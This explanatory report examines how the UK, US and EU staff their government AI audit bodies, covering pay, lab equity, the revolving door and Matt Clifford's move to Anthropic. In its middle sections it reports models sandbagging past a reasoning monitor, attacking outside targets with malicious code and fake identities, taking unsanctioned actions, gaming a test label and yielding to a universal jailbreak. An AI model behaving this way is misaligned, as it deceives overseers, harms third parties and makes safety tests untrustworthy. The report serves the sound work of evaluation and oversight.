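# Staffing government AI auditors: expertise, pay and movement of staff between regulators and AI labs

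## What government AI auditors do and why staffing them is hard

A government AI auditor tests AI systems and assesses their developers' safety claims, either as a public employee or under a public body's direction. The developers are labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The job is only a few years old. In 2023 Britain set up what it called the first state body for the safety of advanced AI. The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments had to develop their own technical expertise to act responsibly in such a new field. Most people with that expertise work for a lab or could get a job at one.

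Testers in older industries can rely on settled methods. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, for which the US road safety agency runs crash tests with dummies, publishes the measurements and sets national standards. AI has no agreed equivalent, so the people who run the tests largely have to invent them too, which makes the quality of the staff especially important.

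### One model test, step by step

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British body carried out tests before it changed its name in February 2025. Some details will be out of date, but the order of work is still a fair guide.

A test of an unreleased model starts with an agreement on access. The institute wants both the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It asks to switch safeguards on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) and to talk regularly with the engineers who know it best. It also seeks guarantees that the lab will not log its queries, because logs would reveal the tests. Whoever negotiates the agreement has to know enough machine learning to notice what a lab has left out. Security staff then guard what the lab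 provides. Each company and each pre-release exercise gets a code name, and only people on a named list can see the material.

The institute designs, reviews and approves its experiments, and even drafts the form of the report, before it receives the model, because release may be close by then. Design begins with a risk model, an account of the steps by which someone could use an AI system to cause harm. This work requires biologists, chemists and security specialists. Testing directly whether a model can help cause mass harm would itself be dangerous, so a biologist has to find a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task and show that success at the stand-in is evidence of success at the real one. For hacking, specialists hide a "flag" in a target computer system and see whether the model, working as an agent that takes actions by itself, can find it. The institute also runs uplift studies,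 which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. These studies need someone who can design an experiment on human subjects, including how much time participants get and whether they have a reason to try hard.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked badly. Engineers rewrite the prompts, change the settings, fine-tune the model, break its safeguards and build "scaffolding", software that gives it tools and lets it try again. Labs hire for much the same machine-learning engineering skills. A weak team can do the most damage at this step, because poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe. Even the AI Security Institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much as a determined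 attacker might. Engineers can also overstate a model's abilities if they practise on the same tasks that they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

Statisticians work on the scoring. Language models mark many of the answers against rubrics that experts write, and someone has to check those marks against human ones. Someone also has to establish a baseline from people or earlier models, because a score means little without one. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, staff at the institute's American counterpart examine the statistical and predictive validity of benchmarks and work on measuring partial progress on tasks too hard for a model to finish.

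How thorough a test can be depends on who is available to run it. In the British scheme, light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Standard tests add hands-on elicitation, which takes another week or two. The most thorough tests take several weeks because outside specialists or staff experts spend long sessions probing the model. A body short of specialists could still run the automated tests, but the institute warned against making strong claims based on those alone.

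The remaining work is judging whether the results cross a capability threshold, a level of ability that should trigger protective measures, and whether the lab's argument that its safeguards are good enough holds up. That argument can fail even when every test result in it is correct. For example, the tests may have covered one branch of hacking when the model is much better at another. The institute thought the science was too new for its tests to certify any system as safe.

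In 122 cyber test runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. It found no real-world harm from these actions. The agents' tools, internet access and reduced safeguards made the tests informative but also risky. It takes skilled people to run such tests safely and to work out afterwards what the agents did.

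### The British, American and European bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), it tests models' abilities in cyber security, biology and chemistry, their autonomous behaviour, the strength of their safeguards and their influence on people. It has no statutory power to demand models from labs, which take part voluntarily. eWeek reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended that arrangement but declined to rule out legislation.

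The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI is a research unit within NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards agency, and it too depends on voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, so its role combines testing with advocacy. Officially, it reports to the NIST director, but two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried in November 2026, that it had recently been asked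 to report informally to a White House office as well.

The United States handles classified testing separately. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for advanced cyber capability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this overlap. After the director's decision, the government asks participating developers for access up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

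The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can compel AI labs to comply with the EU AI Act, and began enforcing it on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or when the information it has gathered from the provider is insufficient to judge compliance (European Commission, *Article 92*). These evaluations can include access as deep as the lab's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), with the lab's logging switched off (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, 2026). In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever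 is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The office's tasks also include encouraging the use of AI across European industry (European Commission, *European AI Office*).

An office with the legal power to demand a model's weights still needs engineers who know how to work with them. Skill may matter even more for a body that relies on voluntary cooperation, since a lab has less reason to give access to testers who cannot tell it anything new.

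### Civil service pay and lab equity

Civil services mostly tie pay to the job. Each job has a grade with a published pay scale, and recruits usually start near the bottom. The main American scale, the General Schedule, has fifteen grades of ten steps each, and staff move up the steps largely through time served. Britain and the EU institutions have their own grades. A manager who wants to match an outside offer generally needs a pay exemption, which is permission to pay some staff outside the ordinary scale. The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers technical staff a "base salary" and a "technical talent allowance", according to its guidance for applicants, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The allowance is ordinary pay, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies to the base salary.

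Government hiring rules require open competition, meaning a public advertisement and selection against stated criteria. This is meant to stop officials from giving jobs to friends, but it also makes quick personal offers difficult. Candidates for AISI's technical roles send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews. Some posts then require security vetting. In Britain, the lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest level usually requires ten or more.

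Nationality rules also limit who governments can hire, and they vary by employer. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, but its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. NIST states that CAISSI employs only US citizens. EU officials must normally be citizens of a member state. An Indian citizen working at a San Francisco lab could therefore apply for a technical job at AISI in London, provided it needed no clearance, but could not work at CAISSI's San Francisco office.

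The pay gap between AI labs and government comes mainly from equity (shares, or rights to shares, in the company), which a government can't offer. OpenAI pays its roughly 4,000 workers an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based compensation, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). A few very large grants can raise an average like this, so a typical engineer may get much less.

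Equity also makes leaving a lab expensive. It normally vests over several years, so employees come to own it gradually by staying. Suppose a lab grants an engineer shares worth $1.2 million that vest evenly over four years, and the engineer leaves for government after two. The engineer forfeits the unvested half, worth $600,000 at the original price. If the share price has tripled, the engineer gives up $1.8 million, on top of taking a lower salary. The vested half is worth the same amount, so the engineer also joins the public body owning $1.8 million of shares in a company that the body tests.

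Those shares may be hard to sell while the lab is private. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to list the company on Nasdaq, notes that its main class of shares had no public market before the offering. A listing would make it easier for staff to sell their shares, and some might then feel able to accept a public salary.

Universities, the other obvious place to recruit auditors, are also losing people to AI labs. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as labs hire professors and students away, society risks losing the expertise to govern what the labs build.

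### The revolving door and conflicts of interest

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it oversees, in either direction. The AI Security Institute advertises its hires from industry, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on its technical staff. Much of their value comes from knowing how labs work. Critics worry about capture, in which a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. That worry can involve several different conflicts of interest, and a remedy for one may not address another.

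A tester's current financial stake in a lab is the easiest conflict of interest to see. A tester who owns shares in the company under test stands to lose money if a bad finding delays a release. One who owns shares in a rival has the opposite incentive. Selling the shares removes the conflict, if they can be sold.

Selling shares in a former employer does not remove a tester's loyalty to it. Even an honest tester may trust old colleagues' results and check them less carefully, or may have absorbed the lab's view of which risks are serious. A grudge would also distort the work. The usual answer is to keep the tester off cases that involve the old employer, but the team can then lose the only member who understands that lab's models.

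Testers may go easy on a company that they hope will hire them. This hope can influence people who have never worked at a lab, and shareholder records don't reveal it. It might also have the opposite effect, if an ambitious tester decides that thorough work is more likely to impress a future employer.

Confidential information is at risk of misuse mainly after staff leave. A former tester may know about one lab's unreleased capabilities and go to work for another. Former staff could also reveal government secrets to a lab. AISI does not share its full methods with the labs, and a company that learned how a test worked could train a model to pass it.

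European rules already reflect some of these distinctions. Before appointing an outside expert to evaluate a model, the European Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous twelve months. The expert must declare interests and keep information confidential. The article on experts' independence does not limit where the expert may work next.

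Some argue that governments should compete with the labs for skilled testers by paying enough and hiring quickly. Others would keep the public body at a distance from the labs to protect its independence, and accept a smaller choice of recruits. Still others would have governments bring in experts temporarily, through expert panels, short contracts and secondments (fixed-term loans of staff from one organisation to another).

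## The case for competing with the labs for staff

People who want governments to compete for lab researchers argue that outside testers know only what a lab agrees to show them, while the lab knows how it trained a model, what went wrong along the way and how the model behaves without its safeguards. If the testers also can't build hard tests, a pass means little. People learn to build hard tests for frontier models mostly by working on those models, and only a few companies make them. A public body that refuses to hire from these companies, or can't pay enough to, therefore ends up depending on what they tell it.

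Plenty of evidence supports the gap in knowledge and the danger of weak tests. The evidence is weaker that people learn the skill mainly inside labs, and the case for special pay depends heavily on that claim.

### What outsiders miss

A system card is a lab's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates how much more the lab's own testers can see than outsiders can. When OpenAI staff attacked Astra's safeguards, they could often read the model's full chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and the internal policies behind the safeguards, neither of which ordinary users can see. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. It had no access to the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not compare the two.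 AISI intends to monitor its cyber tests through summaries of a model's reasoning, but on long simulated cyber tasks up to 80 percent of Astra's summaries were missing.

Weak tests can mislead even the people who built the model. OpenAI treats its capability scores as a lower bound, since better elicitation might raise them. A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. With Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

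Astra was told to do this, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But a low score on a dangerous task is now harder to trust, and a tester who has never trained such a model is probably less able to notice that something is wrong.

### The people making the argument

Geoffrey Irving is well placed to judge what lab experience is worth to a government, because he led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI in April 2024 as a research director. He later became its chief scientist. Irving's *Why I joined AISI* gives two main reasons for the move. First, safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so he saw great value in bringing risks into the open, where governments could act on them. He thought most people at labs meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed before caution. Second, he expected to have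 more effect at AISI than on a lab's safety team, because technical work close to policy was even shorter of people, especially senior people, than safety work in general.

Within days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, the safety pledges that labs made at a summit in May 2024.

Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving, for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit research organisation. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he stands by his reasons for joining. But he no longer believes, as he did when he left DeepMind, that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside labs, with their scale and deeper access to frontier models. He now calls that view "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". Some work is easiest to do inside a lab, such as experiments that need full-scale reinforcement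 learning (training by reward) or complete access to the internals of the newest models. But he thinks groupthink and shared culture have helped keep the labs' safety teams within a fairly narrow range of strategies.

Irving's career is good evidence that a government can make use of a senior lab researcher. But his second thoughts weaken the case for hiring from labs, because they suggest that such people arrive with blind spots and that much important research doesn't need a lab. Both essays are recruitment pitches, so neither is neutral. He doesn't mention pay in either, and some senior people will evidently come for the mission.

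In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood doubt that the mission is enough to attract AI experts. They wrote the brief in March 2026 for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. They blame pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules for making the government uncompetitive. In 2025, the maximum salary was $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale and $250,600 on the executive scale. The brief puts the median pay of software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. Experts who join the government may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Among other remedies, the brief suggests that Congress let agencies hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual rules.

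Support for more AI expertise in government extends well beyond people who favour strict oversight. Some supporters mainly want a government that adopts AI quickly, stays ahead of foreign rivals and removes unnecessary regulation before it causes trouble. They argue that a small team of informed analysts could have foreseen AI's growing demand for electricity if Washington had employed one.

Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, made a similar case when the EU AI Office was new. Writing for the Centre for Future Generations, another think tank, they called talent the "number one bottleneck" and asked the Commission to open the post of lead scientific adviser to outside scientists. They worried that one bad appointment would lead to others, because the adviser would influence hiring and good scientists would be reluctant to join an office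 without a well-qualified leader. They noted that in under three months AISI had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier labs. The EU office still had neither an adviser nor a head for its safety unit after more than 100 days.

However, years of lab experience measure the expertise an audit body has hired, not whether that expertise helps it find more problems.

### Do skilled testers find more?

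The Astra card allows one fairly direct comparison between OpenAI and AISI, which both tested whether the model would attack systems outside its assigned task. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding test infrastructure. Astra never attacked it. AISI built a new test that simulated a hard cyber challenge where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), for example by writing malicious code for simulated open-source projects and creating fake identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

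On its own, OpenAI's result of zero would have made Astra look more restrained than it was in AISI's test. OpenAI did warn that its test covered just two planted services and gave limited evidence about other tasks. AISI's result is also limited, because other language models simulated all the tools and Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is fake, the 12 percent is much less worrying. AISI was still running experiments to find out whether that was the case.

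Despite that doubt, AISI had identified a behaviour worth investigating. It based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, and had seen one itself. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that an agent in the institute's earlier cyber tests tried to plant malicious code in a real project and invented identities to get it approved.

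AISI also measured how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing down any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve problems 30.9 minutes long half the time, a measure called the "time horizon", compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model that can solve longer problems this way leaves less reasoning for a monitor to read. AISI cautioned that the estimate might be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. OpenAI still cited the result in its own discussion of the risk, so the government team's work was useful to the lab.

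Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's specialists found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in the spring. A universal jailbreak is one method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on many different requests, and this one worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied.

All this shows that AISI is good at testing, but not that lab alumni are the reason. Comparing it with CAISSI might help, since the two bodies do similar work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in 2026 before CAISI was renamed CAISSI, noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credited AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and CAISSI with finding none.

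In other cards from 2026, the work of CAISI, the American centre, appears in the spring but is largely absent by the autumn. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on cyber tests by CAISI and Britain's AISI. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 reports that AISI tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated network for it to attack. The Astra card, from September, has two sections on AISI's work and none on CAISI's.

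A lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. Salvador and colleagues also describe its staff as talented and say many have worked at frontier companies. Both bodies hired from labs, so we can't learn from comparing them what happens to a body that doesn't hire from labs.

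By Transformer's count, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, part of it from a loan. The gap gives some support to the case for competing for staff, because AISI's freedom to pay technical staff above the ordinary scale presumably helped it grow. But a larger budget also pays for computing power, security and support staff, so not all of the extra funding goes to technical salaries.

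Politics may explain some of the rest. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The timing fits CAISI's disappearance from the system cards, although the ban covered the centre's own reports and may not have affected what labs could publish. System cards are in any case a poor measure of government auditors' work, because the labs write them and they won't include findings that a government keeps secret.

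The clearest evidence on access comes from Britain, where Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5. The institute traced 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in its July cyber runs to that model. According to Ticong, Anthropic then declined to let AISI test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release. The institute's staff were as skilled as before, but they could not find problems in a model they didn't have, and higher salaries would not have changed that. At most, good testers give a lab more reason to want their opinion.

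Government testers' findings also don't always influence what labs and governments decide. Anthropic has said that such findings informed changes to its defences. But the news site Forkast reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly even though AISI's findings suggested that its jailbreaks might be more severe than those in Anthropic's Fable 5. The US government had disabled Fable 5 in June over similar weaknesses. CAISI seems to have tested that model days before it went offline, yet Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision to disable it.

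### Academics and security specialists

One objection to paying lab-level salaries is that governments could hire testers from outside the labs, or hire the organisations they work for, without outbidding OpenAI for its own researchers. The Astra card gives this a good deal of support. Irregular, an AI security company, set Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra's knowledge of biology and its ability to carry out biology tasks, partly on a helpful-only version. Four more private organisations spent the testing period looking for jailbreaks.

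Supporters of competing with the labs can answer that these groups have only the access and time that the lab allows. Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had little time and partly because Astra often recognised that it was being tested. A government that relied on such results would need its own staff who could judge whether the testing had been thorough or rushed.

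Academics without access are in an even weaker position. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a review by the AI security centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The centre compared Anthropic's card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. This work is useful, but the centre did not evaluate the models themselves.

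The objection does reduce the number of posts that need lab alumni. A virologist who designs a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment gains little from having worked at OpenAI, and the same is probably true of many penetration testers. Lab experience should matter most for elicitation, recognising odd behaviour caused by training, and knowing what else a lab could provide when it says it has nothing more to show.

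### AI agents as testers

AI systems now do much of the work that testers did by hand. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to invent jailbreaks and other attacks. One part of the automated attack on Astra's safeguards took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, not counting the attacking models. AISI used language models to simulate every tool in its cyber challenge. In another OpenAI test, Astra worked with up to 64 sub-agents to find new flaws in a web browser and chain them into a working attack. Security experts monitored the test for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas.

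Governments may need fewer people to run tests, but the browser test suggests that judging the tests is harder to hand over to a model. After Astra broke into the browser in 29 hours, experts worked out that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They set the model to work on the official release, which took it another 12 hours. If nobody had checked, OpenAI would have reported a result for a less protected version than the one people use.

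OpenAI found a different kind of flaw in a biology test. The model had to pick proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many of the candidates were correct. When staff analysed the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of the model had inferred the number from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

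Auditors can judge some results without a lab background. On one biosecurity test, Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both scoring criteria. SecureBio's experts drew on their knowledge of biology to raise concerns about efficiency and reliability, which left it unclear whether the plan would work in practice. But auditors need to know how these models learn and behave to decide whether Astra attacked simulated projects because it thought they were fake, or whether a poor score was sandbagging.

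Automation also does little to close the knowledge gap. OpenAI's automated attackers had the same inside access as its staff. A government could run equally capable software and still find less, because it would be attacking from outside with a smaller computing budget.

If this trend continues, a public body may need fewer engineers to run tests and more people who can interpret surprising results. Those people tend to be senior researchers, who are the most expensive to hire away from a lab. This strengthens the case for special pay rates for a few posts but weakens it for a whole workforce.

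## The case for keeping regulators at a distance from the labs

The senior researchers a public body would most like to hire from a lab also have the closest ties to it. They may have friends there, own shares in it and have a good chance of going back. Supporters of strict separation think these ties do more harm than the expertise does good, and that declarations of interest and recusal (withdrawal from matters in which an official has a conflict of interest) can't fully repair the harm. The strictest version of their policy would stop an AI regulator from hiring recent lab staff, and stop its own staff from joining a lab for years after they leave. Campaigners usually ask for only part of this, such as a compulsory wait before officials can join companies they have dealt with.

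The idea that regulators end up serving industry owes much to the economist George Stigler. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries seek regulation because the state can give them subsidies, limit new competitors, curb rival products and fix prices. In return, an industry can offer politicians the votes and resources they need. The public bears the cost, but each person's share is usually too small to be worth a fight. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and tighter where trucks threatened the railways' business. The theory explains why an industry would want a friendly regulator much better than it explains how an individual official becomes friendly.

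### Leniency, shared outlook and inside knowledge

The crudest version of the argument is that officials exchange leniency for a future job. This can happen without anyone proposing a deal. A tester knows which companies hire people with the same skills, guesses that a damaging report would hurt their chances of a job there, and softens it. AI testing is especially open to this because so much of it depends on judgement. A tester can spend a few days less trying to draw out a model's abilities, describe a jailbreak in milder terms, or accept a lab's argument that a borderline result falls below a capability threshold. Each choice might look defensible, and a manager would struggle to tell a softened report from a cautious one. Economists have used the careers of financial regulators to test whether officials trade leniency for jobs, but AI auditing is probably too young to supply similar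 data.

Officials can also favour an industry without hoping for anything from it. The law professor James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in an essay on the financial crisis of 2008. He argued that people tend to adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group, regard as higher in status, or know socially. Bank regulators could therefore come to share bankers' assumptions about which practices were reasonable, while sincerely believing that they were serving the public.

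This could plausibly happen in AI. A government tester may have trained alongside lab researchers, go to the same conferences and think of the labs as the place where the best people work. Eventually, a few days of access before a release may seem normal, and a demand for several months may seem naive. Geoffrey Irving partly blamed "AI lab blinders" for his old view of safety research, and these sound like a mild case of the same problem. He has since changed his mind, so the outlook is evidently not always permanent.

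Cultural capture is hard to prove, since an official may agree with a lab simply because the lab is right. It is also hard to regulate, because selling shares or staying out of a case doesn't remove a tester's assumptions, and a register of interests doesn't record them. This is the best reason supporters of separation have for preferring distance to disclosure.

The remaining worry is that officials who join a lab take inside knowledge of government with them. They may know which ministers are nervous, who really makes decisions and what the state would settle for in a negotiation. British officials had to consider this when the former prime minister Rishi Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official guidance on the job, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, noted that he had had no access to government information for 14 months. The Cabinet Office knew of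 nothing specific that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. But the guidance acknowledged that it was "hard to demonstrate" that everything relevant he had known as prime minister was now out of date.

Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, also went to Anthropic. Under the terms in *Advice letter Liam Booth-Smith External Affairs Anthropic PBC*, he was not to use privileged information from his time in government or deal directly with the UK government on the company's behalf, though he could respond if the government contacted him. A ban on lobbying is fairly easy to check because the officials being lobbied would notice a breach, but the ban on using privileged information depends much more on a former official's own restraint, since the government can't hear what they tell new colleagues.

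This knowledge could be especially useful against a body like AISI, which can't demand access and has to negotiate for it. If a lab knows how badly ministers want to avoid a public refusal, it can offer less access.

### Why AI may be a hard case

Supporters of separation have reasons to think these problems are worse in AI than in most industries. One is that AI has so few employers. A food safety inspector who annoys one company can look for work at hundreds of others. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an AI tester who annoys two of them has lost a large share of potential employers. On the other hand, the labs are fierce rivals, and a tester who embarrasses one might become more attractive to another.

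The money is also far greater. As reported earlier, OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per worker. If that were a yearly sum, and a harsh report cut a tester's chance of such a job by five percentage points, the report would cost the tester an expected $75,000 for each year in that job. In an industry where the outside job paid $100,000 more than the government one, the same drop would cost only $5,000 a year. The numbers are invented apart from OpenAI's average, but they show how even a small effect on someone's job prospects can create a large incentive.

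Tom Darling, who runs the campaign group The New Contract, argues in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) that people who get rich at a lab can't expect others to go on taking them seriously as independent voices. One of his examples is Dean Ball, who advised the US administration on AI policy and then went to work for OpenAI.

However, people who turned down a lab salary to work in government may be unusually hard to tempt with money. The financial argument applies better to staff who see a public job as a step towards a lab than to those who have left a lab for good.

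AI policy circles are also small, particularly in Britain. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* says the small talent pool is part of the reason the revolving door is a particular problem there. It is concerned less with any single appointment than with the effect on political decisions while people are still in office, which it admits is hard to measure.

ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) shows some of these overlaps at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science with public money. In July 2025 the agency's chair, Matt Clifford, was also vice chair of AISI's external advisory board, and David Dalrymple, one of the agency's programme directors, was an unpaid adviser to AISI. Neither arrangement is improper. But the community is so small that an official who thinks a colleague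 is too close to a lab may have to say so about a friend, or about someone who controls research funding.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford's own move to a lab brought these arguments before Parliament in September 2026. His public jobs, as an adviser and as chair of a research agency, did not involve testing models, but he had helped to create the body that tests them.

Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist by background, became ARIA's first chair in July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists his other posts. He represented the prime minister in preparations for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, and joined the AI Safety Institute's advisory board the day after that role ended. In summer 2024 he led the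 review for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and in January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. He left that job during 2025 but remained ARIA's chair.

The government had attached detailed conditions to Clifford's job as adviser. He could not make new investments in AI companies. He had to try to sell his stake in the AI company Faculty for no more than it was worth when he signed the agreement, and he did sell it. He also had to stay out of investment decisions at his venture capital firm until ten weeks after the appointment ended. The conditions dealt thoroughly with what he owned but did not restrict which company he could work for afterwards.

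Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). They assessed whether he could remain chair of ARIA. In August he agreed with them to recuse himself from decisions that might be seen to benefit Anthropic, and not to use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage.

Anthropic announced on 2 September that Clifford would be its managing director of international affairs, in charge of its work with governments outside North America. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reports that he joined a policy and global affairs team of 70. He said that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over how AI was built and used, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

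Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected at once in a letter to the AI minister on 4 September. The letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called the new job a "global lobbying role" and said that keeping the ARIA chair alongside it created "a clear conflict of interest". Onwurah pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, and asked whether the government could imagine any conflict too serious for recusal to manage.

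In reply to the criticism, Anthropic said that ARIA and the business ministry had both approved the arrangement, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* adds that, according to Anthropic, Clifford had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers. The separation mattered because ARIA buys a commercial licence from Anthropic, as it does from other AI providers.

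The Next Web, citing the Guardian, reports broader concerns from two other critics. Beeban Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, argued that rebuilding trust requires a clear line between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that if someone takes a detailed understanding of AI policy to a private company soon after leaving government, the state may be in a weaker position when it later wants to argue for caution.

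Clifford announced on 7 September that he would leave ARIA so that his new job would not become "a distraction" from its work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said nobody had asked him to resign. The government asked him to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor, and he agreed.

For those two months, McDonald set stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford had to stay out of any decision that might shape the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately benefited Anthropic, even indirectly. McDonald said he was confident in these terms, but he also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts. Onwurah had asked what conflict would be too serious for recusal,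 and McDonald did not name one. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne MP asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy jobs and big technology companies.

Clifford's case illustrates how hard recusal becomes when a person's employer has interests across most of an agency's work. Recusal terms broad enough to remove most of the conflicts would leave a chair with little to do. A government AI auditor from a lab would have a similar problem, because a finding about one company's model can affect all its rivals. The Next Web notes that nobody has alleged any impropriety by Clifford, so the case is not evidence that officials trade leniency for jobs.

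Clifford's resignation also resolved only some of the objections. Onwurah objected to his holding both jobs at once, and he fixed that by giving one up. Brake's objection still stands, because Clifford has the same knowledge after resigning as chair of ARIA. Meeting that objection would require a long wait between the two jobs, and Darling wants the law to impose one on anyone who moves from policymaking into the companies they were meant to regulate.

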